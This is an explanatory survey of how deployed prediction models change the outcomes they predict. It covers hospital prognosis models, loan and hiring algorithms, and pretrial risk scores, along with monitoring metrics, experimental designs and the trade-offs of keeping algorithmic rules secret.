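A prediction model can change whether a hospital patient survives by influencing the treatment her doctors choose, even if she has never heard of the model and so cannot adapt to it. When the hospital later checks the model, it compares the predictions with outcomes the model helped to bring about. This comparison can make a harmful model look accurate and a useful one appear to be failing.

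### A harmful prediction that comes true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre decides to keep the therapy for patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit most. Some real scores have a similar purpose. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis.

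In an invented example, half of the centre's patients have slow-growing tumours, and 80% of them survive for six months. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive. Everyone received radiotherapy when the centre collected these records, and the model learns both rates exactly. The centre then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%, so patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy and their survival rate falls from 50% to 30%.

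The centre monitors the model's discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| For 100 patients with each kind of tumour | Before deployment | After deployment |
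|---|---|---|
| Survivors: slow-growing, fast-growing | 80, 50 | 80, 30 |
| Deaths: slow-growing, fast-growing | 20, 50 | 20, 70 |
| Pairs of one survivor and one death | 9,100 | 9,900 |
| Pairs in the right order | 4,000 | 5,600 |
| Tied pairs | 4,100 | 3,700 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The AUC rises because all the extra deaths occur among patients the model had already ranked lower. Anyone who watched only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

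Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if a group of patients fares worse than under the old treatment policy. They prove that a model can be both. Their setting has one treatment and two groups of patients, and the mix of patients stays the same after deployment. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one, and now they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold.

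If the model predicts a good outcome, such as survival, and the treatment makes neither group worse off, the model will be self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if its use takes the treatment away from a group that benefited. These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy before deployment, so a model that tested well at other hospitals can still be both self-fulfilling and harmful.

A rising AUC can also be good news. In this setting only one group's treatment changes, and the AUC rises when the outcomes of the two groups move further apart. If the centre had previously treated no one and then gave an effective therapy to patients with a good prognosis, the gap would widen because those patients lived longer. One therefore has to know the old policy and the purpose of the model before reading anything into the AUC:

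| Whom doctors treat after deployment | Whom they treated before | A higher AUC means | A lower AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this only for reviewing a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper evaluation. In simulations, they found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient data, so they don't show how common such models are. The proofs do not yet cover models with many features or treatment policies that already varied between patients, as most hospitals' policies do.

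### What calibration adds

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so the cancer model would have the same AUC if it predicted survival of 8% and 5%. A calibration check would show the change at the centre, where the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% survive.

In the same two-group setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if deploying it did not change patients' outcomes. If the model predicts 50% survival for a group and is calibrated both before and after deployment, then half of that group survived under the old treatment policy and half survive under the new one. Either doctors did not change the group's treatment, or the change had no effect on survival. A hospital that judges models by whether they stay calibrated will therefore favour models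 that do not improve outcomes.

The theorem assumes that each prediction belongs to a single group. A larger model may predict 50% survival for patients who differ in other ways. Suppose that stopping treatment lowers survival from 60% to 40% for half of these patients, and raises it from 40% to 60% for the rest by sparing them side effects. Overall survival is still 50%, so the model stays calibrated even though stopping treatment changed every patient's chance of survival.

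Retraining the model would remove the calibration error that alerted the cancer centre to a problem. The new model predicts 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as they go untreated. Because 30% is below the 60% threshold, they go untreated, and 30% survive again the following year. The model is now performatively stable and calibrated, and its AUC is still 0.75. Survival no longer falls from one year to the next, so the centre could discover the harm only by checking records from before the first model.

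*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, so these patients do not get it and die. The retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

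### Models that are victims of their own success

A model that prompts effective treatment has the opposite problem of looking inaccurate, like the readmission model whose predictions turned out wrong because the follow-up care worked. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out that hospitals deploy such models to change what staff do, and so to change outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues add that models prompting the most successful treatment may therefore look the least accurate.

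Suppose a model raises alerts for 200 of 1,000 patients on a hospital's wards. Under ordinary care, 40% of the alerted patients and 5% of the others would deteriorate. The hospital first runs the model without showing staff the alerts. It then starts showing the alerts, and staff respond with extra care that prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations among alerted patients.

| | Alerts hidden from staff | Staff respond to alerts |
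|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 200 alerted patients | 80 | 20 |
| Deteriorations among the other 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 40% | 10% |
| Deteriorations that had an alert | 67% | 33% |
| Patients without an alert who stayed well | 95% | 95% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The model flags the same patients in both columns, and 60 fewer of them deteriorate, yet most of the monitoring figures are much worse. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the predicted risk for the flagged patients drops from 40% to 10%. If staff give extra care only when the risk is above 20%, these patients no longer get it, and the 60 deteriorations return.

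*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a successful influenza vaccination campaign. Once most people are vaccinated, the risk of influenza looks low, and a naive analyst might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine. The paper's second example is a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. A risk score identifies the danger, and doctors take patients off the drug. If analysts then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, they will underestimate the drug's danger. If they keep updating the score this way, it can settle or keep oscillating, like the lender's credit limits.

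The damage from retraining depends on how often alerts change outcomes. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a deterioration, then simulated retraining at a range of prevention rates. A rate of about 10% came closest to their observations. They estimate that any single retraining would lower CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses would accumulate with repeated retraining.

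Other simulations have produced larger losses. In one by Vaid and colleagues, which used data on 130,000 critical care admissions, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining (HealthDay, 2023). Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly classes as low-risk.

Colacci and colleagues also tried leaving out patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them, and report that this may help. But it could also make a model overestimate risk. In the ward example, the hospital would drop 180 patients, 120 of whom would have stayed well anyway. The only alerted patients left in the data would be the 20 who deteriorated, so a model trained on that data would predict certain deterioration after any alert. It would still rank alerted patients highest, but its estimates of their risk would be far too high.

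Hospitals can also choose the wrong model if they compare candidates on patients who received an effective treatment. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens prove that this can happen when analysts average the AUCs of treated and untreated patients in a randomised trial. The estimate penalises a model for giving high risk scores to patients whose bad outcomes the treatment prevents. A hospital could reject the model that is best at identifying the patients it can help.

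### Which figures can reveal a time paradox?

In the cancer and ward examples, the right decision stayed the same throughout. Patients with fast-growing tumours should have had radiotherapy, and the alerted patients should have had extra care. In a time paradox, the right decision changes, but the AUC may still not reflect the change.

Suppose a lender approves two equally large groups of borrowers, salaried and self-employed, and breaks even if 80% repay. When loan officers decide, 95% of salaried borrowers and 85% of self-employed borrowers repay. Once borrowers know that an algorithm decides, the self-employed repayment rate falls to 70% and the salaried rate stays the same. The lender now loses money on its loans to the self-employed, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.72.

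Calibration shows that something has changed, because the lender's model predicts that 85% of self-employed borrowers will repay and only 70% do. But a recession could produce the same gap, and calibration doesn't show which response is right. The lender's model and the ward model both predict more of an outcome than occurs, and retraining corrects the predictions of both. The corrected predictions lead the lender to stop making these loans, which is sensible as long as the algorithm decides, but they lead the ward's staff to withdraw care that was working.

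Deployment affects some measures of accuracy less than others. In the ward example, the negative predictive value, which is the share of patients without an alert who stayed well, was 95% throughout. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proves that this value is unaffected if the model influences care only through its alerts. In the paper's simulations, however, the share of alerts followed by the outcome was off by about 65% once the model had raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points.

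Doctors who see the predicted risk itself may also give extra care to patients just below the alert threshold, which can make the negative predictive value look too good. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) expect this error for a model of hospital readmission. They also warn that the model can directly influence the recorded outcome. If emergency doctors readmit a patient because the model rated her high-risk, the prediction will look correct whether or not she needed to be readmitted.

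A hospital could monitor patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy. Comparing deaths before and after deployment for each tumour type would have exposed the harm at the cancer centre. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think such monitoring is sometimes warranted, and criticise US and European medicines regulators for concentrating on predictive performance. But death rates can also change for other reasons, so they prefer to give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that even a good model may not improve outcomes, because doctors may ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer.

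### The outcomes nobody observes

Two hospitals could have identical records after deployment and need opposite decisions. At both, every alerted patient receives extra care, and 10% of them deteriorate. At the first hospital, 40% would have deteriorated without the extra care, so it should keep the alerts. At the second, patients have become healthier since the developers trained the model, and 10% would have deteriorated even without the extra care, so the alerts waste staff time. The records can't distinguish these cases because they don't show what would have happened to the alerted patients without the extra care.

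Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues therefore argue in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that a model that triggers treatment should predict a patient's risk if nobody intervenes. For the alerted patients in the first hospital, that risk is still 40%, however well the extra care works. Feng and colleagues define monitoring figures in the same way. In their readmission example, they would ask how many of the patients predicted to return if they had no follow-up appointment would in fact do so.

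Ansari and colleagues show how to estimate such figures from ordinary records if one knows the effect of the treatment. In the ward example, 10% of alerted patients deteriorate, and extra care lowers each alerted patient's risk by 30 percentage points. Adding the two gives the true figure of 40%, the rate without extra care. But if the hospital wrongly believed that extra care lowered the risk by only 10 points, the same method would give 20%.

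The effect of a treatment is hard to estimate from records in which doctors chose whom to treat. Adding "received treatment" to the model as a feature does not solve this. Sicker patients are more likely to get treatment, so a model may learn that treatment goes with higher risk, and the gap between its predictions and the outcomes can widen.

Even a correct prediction of a patient's risk without treatment is not enough to decide who should be treated. Balcarcel and colleagues note that of two patients with the same high risk of death, one may benefit from ECMO while for the other it is futile. The decision depends on the difference between a patient's chances with and without the treatment. At the cancer centre, radiotherapy raises survival by 20 percentage points for patients with fast-growing tumours. If patients with slow-growing tumours would survive equally well without it, the centre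 could treat only the fast-growing tumours and keep everyone's survival at its original level with half the treatments. The centre adopted the opposite policy, and it cannot tell from its records whether patients with slow-growing tumours need radiotherapy, because all of them have received it.

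## Can the shift be measured before full deployment?

A lender that wants to replace its loan officers with an algorithm has records only from when officers made every decision. Schmitt (2026) proves in *Algometrics* that such records, no matter how many there are, cannot generally show how well a model will predict once people act on its forecasts. He writes about financial markets, where trades based on forecasts move prices, but his argument also applies to loans.

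### What past records leave open

Schmitt's model covers a single step. An outcome *Y* depends on the history *H* and on an action *A* that someone takes because of a forecast:

*Y* = μ(*H*) + β*A* + noise

Here μ(*H*) is the average outcome if nobody acts, and β is the effect of the action. Nobody acted on a forecast while the historical records were being collected, so *A* was always zero, and any value of β would have produced the same records. Once someone acts, the average squared error of the forecasts depends on β, which can't be estimated from those records.

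In the lending example, *A* is 0 when an officer decides and 1 when a known algorithm decides. The estimate of μ from the officers' files is 90%. Under the algorithm, borrowers will repay 90% of the time if β is zero, 70% if it is −20 points, and 95% if it is +5 points, but the officers' files look the same in all three cases.

Choosing the model with the best historical score does not avoid the problem, because the ranking of models can reverse. Schmitt compares a model that forecasts the full value of a market signal with a cautious one that forecasts a quarter of it. When traders act on a forecast, their trades push the outcome the other way, and they push harder as more of them adopt the model. With the strength of this effect and the noise that Schmitt chose, his formula gives these average squared errors:

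| Adoption | Full forecast | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (historical data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| About 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

A developer who looked only at historical data would choose the full forecast, which has the larger error once adoption passes 0.44. Schmitt notes that published investment signals tend to lose predictive power as they become widely known, but his numbers illustrate the mathematics and do not describe a real market.

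Records from an earlier algorithm may not show how people will respond to a new one. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) proves that when users act strategically, data gathered under one algorithm can be arbitrarily bad for predicting a platform's payoff under another. Liu and colleagues point out that a model usually gives the same score to everyone with the same features, so its records contain no similar people with different scores to compare. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) examines when records that include past predictions can still reveal the effect of those predictions.

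A cut-off score makes it possible to measure part of the shift. If a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600, applicants at 599 and 600 are nearly alike except for the decision, so any later difference between them probably comes from the decision. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It measures the effect only near the cut-off, and it fails if people manipulate scores to get just past the cut-off, as families or officials did with Colombia's poverty score. It also cannot measure a loss of trust, because applicants on both sides of the cut-off know that an algorithm decides.

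Schmitt proposes varying the action at random. If a lender randomly assigns borrowers to an officer or the algorithm, the difference in average repayment between the two groups estimates β. He proves a bound on the error of such estimates that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the bound takes four times as many observations. The proof assumes a linear, short-term response. Resentment that builds up over several years would not appear in the estimate.

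### Crossing the decider with the label

In a simple trial of this kind, β combines everything that changes when an algorithm takes over, including its decisions and borrowers' beliefs about who made them. An experiment can separate the two by varying who decides independently of who borrowers hear is deciding, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did in their cooperation games. Suppose the lender randomly divides similar borrowers into four groups and finds these repayment rates, which continue the invented example:

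| | Borrowers hear that an officer decides | Borrowers hear that an algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| An officer decides | 90% | 70% |
| The algorithm decides | 90% | 70% |

In the table, repayment depends only on what borrowers are told, so their beliefs account for the whole 20-point fall. A before-and-after comparison would cover only the top-left and bottom-right cells. It would show the same fall if borrowers ignored what they were told and the algorithm set terms that were harder to meet, or if beliefs and terms each accounted for 10 points. A randomised trial in which every borrower is told the truth rules out a recession as the cause, but it covers the same two cells, so it cannot separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of terms.

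The lender must choose when to tell borrowers who decides on their loans. If it tells them after they sign, the experiment measures only how the label affects repayment. If it tells them before they apply, some may stay away and others may tailor their applications. That is closer to a real launch, but the groups who get loans may then differ. The borrowers in each row of the table can also differ if the algorithm approves people whom the officers would have refused.

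About 59 borrowers in each cell are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real. Detecting a fall to only 83%, about the size that Dvorak and colleagues' trust game would suggest, would take about 370 per cell.

Detecting a fall in repayment is easier than deciding how to respond, which depends on whether the loans still break even. If 70% of 59 borrowers repay, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 82%, which includes the lender's break-even rate of 80%. The lender would need about 165 borrowers in that group for an 80% chance of ruling out break-even. Testing is still cheap compared with a failed launch. Each borrower who hears "algorithm" costs the lender an average of 25 in lost profit, so two groups of 59 would cost 2,950, whereas a launch to 10,000 such borrowers would cost 250,000.

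In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test for whether predictions themselves change outcomes. An analyst gives different groups different predictions and checks whether the distributions of their outcomes differ significantly. The test often worked, but they also found "regions of indistinguishability", where the effect existed but the permitted number of interventions was too small to detect it. They warn that this matters where samples are scarce, expensive or unethical to obtain. For example, to test whether pessimistic forecasts shorten lives, a hospital would have to give some patients' doctors forecasts it did not believe.

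### Replacing the deceptive cells

The crossed experiment has two cells in which the lender misleads borrowers about who decides. Researchers sometimes accept deception in short studies. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), they told all participants that an AI had produced the answers and explanations, even when people had written them. Afterwards they revealed the truth and asked participants to reaffirm their consent. A lender would have to keep up the deception until the loan was due, and by then a borrower might have defaulted because of it.

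Dvorak and colleagues' games avoided false statements by having players choose for both cases. In some treatments of *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, chance determined which choice counted. This works in a game that lasts minutes, but a borrower cannot repay the same loan twice under different conditions, so the lender could only ask her what she would do in each case.

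For real loans, the lender could replace the false statements with silence. Suppose that a quarter of borrowers suspect an algorithm when they hear nothing, and that those who suspect it repay as if they knew:

| | The lender names the decider truthfully | The lender says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| An officer decides | 90% | 85% |
| The algorithm decides | 70% | 85% |

The right-hand column shows that the algorithm's decisions make no difference when borrowers' beliefs are the same. The bottom row shows that disclosing the algorithm lowers repayment by 15 points. The remaining 5 points of the original fall appear in the top row, where naming the officer reassures the borrowers who had suspected a machine. The comparison fails if borrowers can tell who decided without being told, for instance because an approval arrives seconds after they apply at midnight.

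The lender could also have both an officer and the algorithm assess every application, and study only the loans that both approve on the same terms. It could then truthfully tell some borrowers that an officer approved their loan and others that an algorithm did. An ethics committee might still object that each statement omits the other approval. The result would also provide no evidence about borrowers on whom the officer and the algorithm disagree.

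An experimenter can study strategic responses by varying what people hear about the rule. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), some listeners to a music service learned that its algorithm used their likes and dislikes, and others that it used how long they stayed on a song. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have changed their behaviour because they guessed the experiment's purpose, but give evidence against this. Their design also measures average responses and provides little information about individuals. This is a serious limitation for an employer or a lender, because people's ranking changes when some respond more than others.

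### Why a pilot can mislead

Users of most real platforms receive no explanation of the algorithm and learn how it works through repeated use, as *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* notes. A pilot may end before they have learned much. Suppose that in the first quarter 10% of the lender's borrowers believe an algorithm makes the decisions, and that this share grows by 10 points each quarter. Every 10 points lowers the repayment rate by 2 points, so quarterly repayment over a one-year pilot is 88%, 86%, 84% and 82%. The lender makes a profit in every quarter of the pilot, with average repayment of 85%, but only breaks even in the fifth quarter and loses money from the sixth.

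A pilot's size matters as well as its length. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) analyses a platform that tries a new recommendation policy on a small share of its traffic. Creators keep making content for the old policy, which still determines almost all their earnings. The pilot therefore tests the new policy on content that a full launch would have changed, and can miss some of the policy's benefits. Similarly, few borrowers would pay off a debt to satisfy a rule that applied to one application in fifty.

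The people in a pilot may also respond differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study cases in which both a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population react to predictions. In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the predictions come true, but the wider population's reactions make them fail. Suppose a lender tries its algorithm on loyal customers, who repay as predicted because they want to keep their accounts. The model would appear accurate until the lender used it for new customers.

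A programme can do better in a pilot than at full scale if staff numbers don't grow with the number of users. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because the non-profit running it had too few staff to respond to more patients as promptly. In the mathematical model in *Operational Dosage* (2024), an organisation that adds users without adding staff may overestimate the effect at full scale. A lender could make the same mistake if its pilot included a helpline for confused borrowers.

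### Judges who see the score in half their cases

Officials who use an algorithm's advice may also behave differently in a trial than in full deployment. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, re-examined a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. From 2017 to 2019, a judge deciding on pretrial release saw a defendant's risk score only if the case number was even. Analysts of such trials usually assume that showing the score in one case does not affect the decision in another. Raji and Liu doubt this, because people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees scores in only half her cases may ignore them altogether, although she would rely on them if she always had them.

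One model includes a judge's responsiveness, which is the probability that she follows the recommendation when it differs from her own view. In an invented example, responsiveness rises linearly from 20% to 80% as the share of her cases in which she sees a score rises from zero to 100%. Suppose the tool recommends release for 30% of defendants, all of whom she would otherwise have detained, and its other recommendations match her own decisions. If she sees scores in half her cases, she follows 50% of the recommendations she disagrees with, so the tool changes her decision in 15% of the cases where she sees a score. If she sees scores in every case, she follows 80% of those recommendations, and the tool changes her decision in 24% of cases. A trial that showed her scores in every other case would therefore produce an estimate of 15% and understate the effect of full adoption.

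Alternating between cases can also overestimate the effect. A judge with limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings may heed them while they are rare and ignore them once they accompany every second case. In a third version of the model, judges lose trust as they see the tool make mistakes, so its accuracy affects how much they use it. Liu and colleagues add that officials who know they are in a trial may give the tool more attention than they would in routine work.

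Raji and Liu recommend assigning whole judges at random, so that some see scores in all their cases and others in none. This was impossible in the published Dane County analysis, which covered only one judge. A test in that analysis found no statistically significant effects of one case on another. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled which cases had scores but kept the share of cases with scores at one half, so it could not detect a response to that share.

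They then simulated trials with several judges, using the Dane County cases. Giving all the scored cases to one of two judges, rather than dividing them equally, changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These figures show how much the design could matter if judges behave as the model assumes, but they are not evidence that judges behave that way. The researchers treated the real judge's decisions as the ones she would have made without the score, even when she had seen it. They say the simulations illustrate the model and support no statistical conclusions.

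### Testing a change of policy

People other than the algorithm's users and those it makes decisions about can also react to it. A World Bank blog post on evaluating algorithms suggests that if an algorithm led to many more releases before trial, those who bring the initial charges might start bringing more serious ones. The algorithm's input would then include different charges for the same conduct. Neither the crossed experiment nor randomly assigning judges would reveal this if the same prosecutors handled cases in every group.

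This is a practical reason why Liu and colleagues think an organisation should evaluate an algorithm as a change of policy. The evaluation has to cover how officials use the algorithm's advice and how their decisions affect the outcomes the organisation cares about. Officials may ignore the advice. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, employment caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions of programmes for jobseekers. But even a weak predictor might improve outcomes if it makes officials more consistent or brings more oversight.

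Before-and-after studies can measure a policy's overall effect if nothing else changed at the same time. In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a financial bond unless they gave a reason. Liu and colleagues summarise a study that found judges became more lenient overall, but more so for white defendants than for Black defendants at the same risk level. The study measured the combined effect of the score and the new legal duty, so a county introducing the score without the duty could not assume the same result.

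Randomising whole communities would capture more of the response. Raji and Liu describe experiments in which economists assigned help to different shares of jobseekers in different labour markets. A lender could randomly assign towns to have the algorithm decide none, a quarter, half or all of their loans, and announce this locally. Borrowers in the last group would know that the algorithm decided every loan and could share what they learned about it, and loan officers would adjust to a settled arrangement. The results would show the model's performance at each level of adoption, which Schmitt calls a crowding curve. The lender would need many towns, because an event such as a factory closure can affect all of a town's borrowers at once.

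Such experiments expose people to decisions that may harm them. Liu and colleagues want clear rules for stopping early, and accept that some interventions may be unethical to test at all. Stopping early works poorly if the harm appears as slowly as a loan default.

### Performative power

If experiments show that people react, the organisation still needs a way to express how much. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions could cause:

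P = the maximum over actions *f* of the average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_f(*u*)

Here *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s current data, and *z*_f(*u*) is the data that person would have if the firm took action *f*. The analyst chooses the people, the actions and the measure of distance. Because P is a maximum, the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P. An outsider can estimate that bound without knowing the firm's goals or how its market works.

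If the lender's actions include replacing its officers with an announced algorithm, and the data record whether each borrower repays, the lender's performative power is at least 20 percentage points. Unlike the sensitivity ε in the theory of retraining, performative power captures the loss of trust. The true figure may be higher. If 25% of borrowers stopped repaying and another 5% started, the repayment rate would fall by 20 points, although 30% had changed their behaviour.

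Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from anticipating people's responses, so training on existing data is nearly the best it can do. Schmitt similarly shows that the gap between a model's error on historical data and its error once deployed is small if the firm's actions are small or outcomes barely respond to them. By his account, a complicated model that handles a few loans may be safer to judge on past data than a simple one that handles them all.

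A firm's performative power can change even if its algorithm doesn't. In Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic applicants, this power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person, and it falls when people have other options. Two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none, because applicants don't need to make any effort to satisfy either firm. A lender might therefore measure little gaming while its rivals still use loan officers, and much more once those rivals have bought the same algorithm.

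## Does secrecy solve the problem?

A lender whose borrowers react badly to its algorithm may decide not to tell them about it. Such opacity can mean hiding that an algorithm makes the decision, which features it uses, or how it weighs them. Hiding each of these could prevent a different response.

| What the lender hides | What this could prevent | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| That an algorithm decides | Loss of trust, and attempts to please a machine | Adapt to the rule they think a loan officer uses |
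| Which features the algorithm uses | Changes aimed at those features | Guess the features |
| How the algorithm weighs them | Changes just large enough to pass | Improve every feature they know about |

None of these secrets helps when the decision itself changes the outcome, as a higher interest rate can.

Institutions often disclose part of how an algorithm works and keep the rest secret. Cofone and Strandburg note that banks and credit bureaus disclose the features they use but not the exact weights. Hiding the features may achieve little once people know about the algorithm, because they adapt to whatever they assume an algorithm rewards, like the job applicants who played up their analytical side. Disclosure can even reduce exaggeration, as it did in the University of Georgia's video interviews.

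### The case for secrecy

Secrecy worked in the earlier pass-mark example. Until the lender published its mark of 600, it made no mistakes and applicants spent nothing on raising their scores. An algorithm may need secrecy more than a human judge does. A judge who notices that every defendant has started wearing a suit can stop giving weight to suits, as Cofone and Strandburg point out, whereas a model returns the same result for the same input until someone changes it. Tax authorities have a further reason for secrecy, because they can audit only some returns. If a tax office audited every return that claimed more than 5,000 in expenses, cheats would claim 4,999. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula that scores returns for audit and the scores it produces. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold investigative techniques if disclosure could help people get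 around the law.

For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. The head of analytics at one tax agency would tell the public which sectors the agency was modelling for fraud, but feared the model would become less useful if its weights were public. A police contractor worried that gangs would send nine people through an application process to find a loophole that a tenth person could reliably use to get passports.

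Some agencies also hid parts of the model from their own staff. One told its tax auditors what the model predicted, such as bankruptcy within six months, but not what made a particular business look risky. The agency feared that auditors would otherwise let their idea of how the model worked guide their investigations, and that their findings would distort the next model when used as training data.

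Veale found that most of these fears did not come from experience with deployed systems. He also notes that the British and Dutch prison systems publish the weights of their models of reoffending. This is only weak evidence that a tax agency could safely do the same. Models of reoffending tend to rely heavily on criminal history, which a prisoner cannot change, whereas a business can easily change what it claims.

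### When applicants half-know the rule

The lender's perfect record at a mark of 600 depended on applicants knowing nothing about it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied the more realistic case in which applicants infer a secret rule from other people's results. They compare the errors a decision-maker makes in this case with those it would make if it published the same rule:

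Price of opacity = error rate when applicants respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the published rule

If the price is positive, secrecy makes decisions less accurate.

In the pass-mark example, everyone can gain up to 20 points by gaming the score. The lender can set the mark at 600, which ignores gaming, or at 620, which accounts for it. The table gives the number of correct decisions out of 200.

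| What applicants believe | True mark is 600 | True mark is 620 |
|---|---|---|
| They have no idea, so nobody changes a score | 200 | 180 |
| The mark is 610 | 190 | 180 |
| The mark is 630 | 200 | 190 |
| They know the true mark | 180 | 200 |

If the true mark is 620 and applicants think it is 610, secrecy adds 20 errors in 200, a price of opacity of 10 percentage points. If the true mark is 600, secrecy never adds errors in this table and usually reduces them. A mark of 620 works only if good borrowers who start between 600 and 619 know they have to raise their scores.

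Even a small misunderstanding can cause many errors. Suppose applicants believe the mark is 619 when it is 620. They are wrong about only one starting score, 619. But the 19 good borrowers who start between 600 and 618 raise their scores to 619 and miss by a point, and the one who starts at 619 sees no need to raise theirs. The lender refuses all 20. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes in this way the "enlargement set".

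They prove that secrecy makes decisions less accurate if this set's share of cases is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Everyone in the set would pass under the published rule but fails under the secret one. Some of them should fail, but the published rule would have accepted those people by mistake, so they cannot outnumber its errors. Suppose the published rule gets 3% of cases wrong and secrecy changes the result in 10%. Secrecy then corrects at most 3% of cases and introduces errors in at least 7%, so the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points.

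Ghalme and colleagues also ran simulations on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. The simulated lender used a method that Hardt and colleagues had designed to withstand gaming. Keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the lender rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a published rule.

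Applicants with few useful contacts did worst. In one simulated case, an applicant would have got a loan if she had changed nothing. But all but one of her contacts had been refused, which gave her such a distorted idea of the rule that she changed her features and was refused too. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that the price of opacity can be positive. It also describes other research in which unequal access to examples led to unfair decisions between groups.

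The simulations used the platform's own risk ratings as the correct answers, so they do not show how many bad loans secrecy would cause. They also assume that the lender hides its rule but sets it as if everyone knew it. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses could choose a better rule, but secrecy makes those guesses harder to predict.

### When publishing the rule helps an employer

An employer may gain from publishing its hiring rule even if it could keep the rule perfectly secret. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer that pays a fixed wage and uses two features to look for able workers. One is education, which makes workers more productive and takes able people less effort. The other, such as wearing glasses, has no effect on productivity but happens to be more common among able applicants. Anyone who knew that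 this second feature counted could easily acquire it, so when the employer publishes its rule, everyone does, and the feature no longer helps to identify able applicants.

In an invented example, 50 able and 50 less able people apply for jobs that pay 10. Without education, an able worker produces 16 and a less able one produces nothing. Education adds 4 to either's output, and it costs an able person 5 and a less able person 12. Eighty percent of the able applicants wear glasses, as do 20% of the others.

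| | Secret rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants who get an education | 0 | 50 |
| Able workers hired | 40 | 50 |
| Less able workers hired | 10 | 0 |
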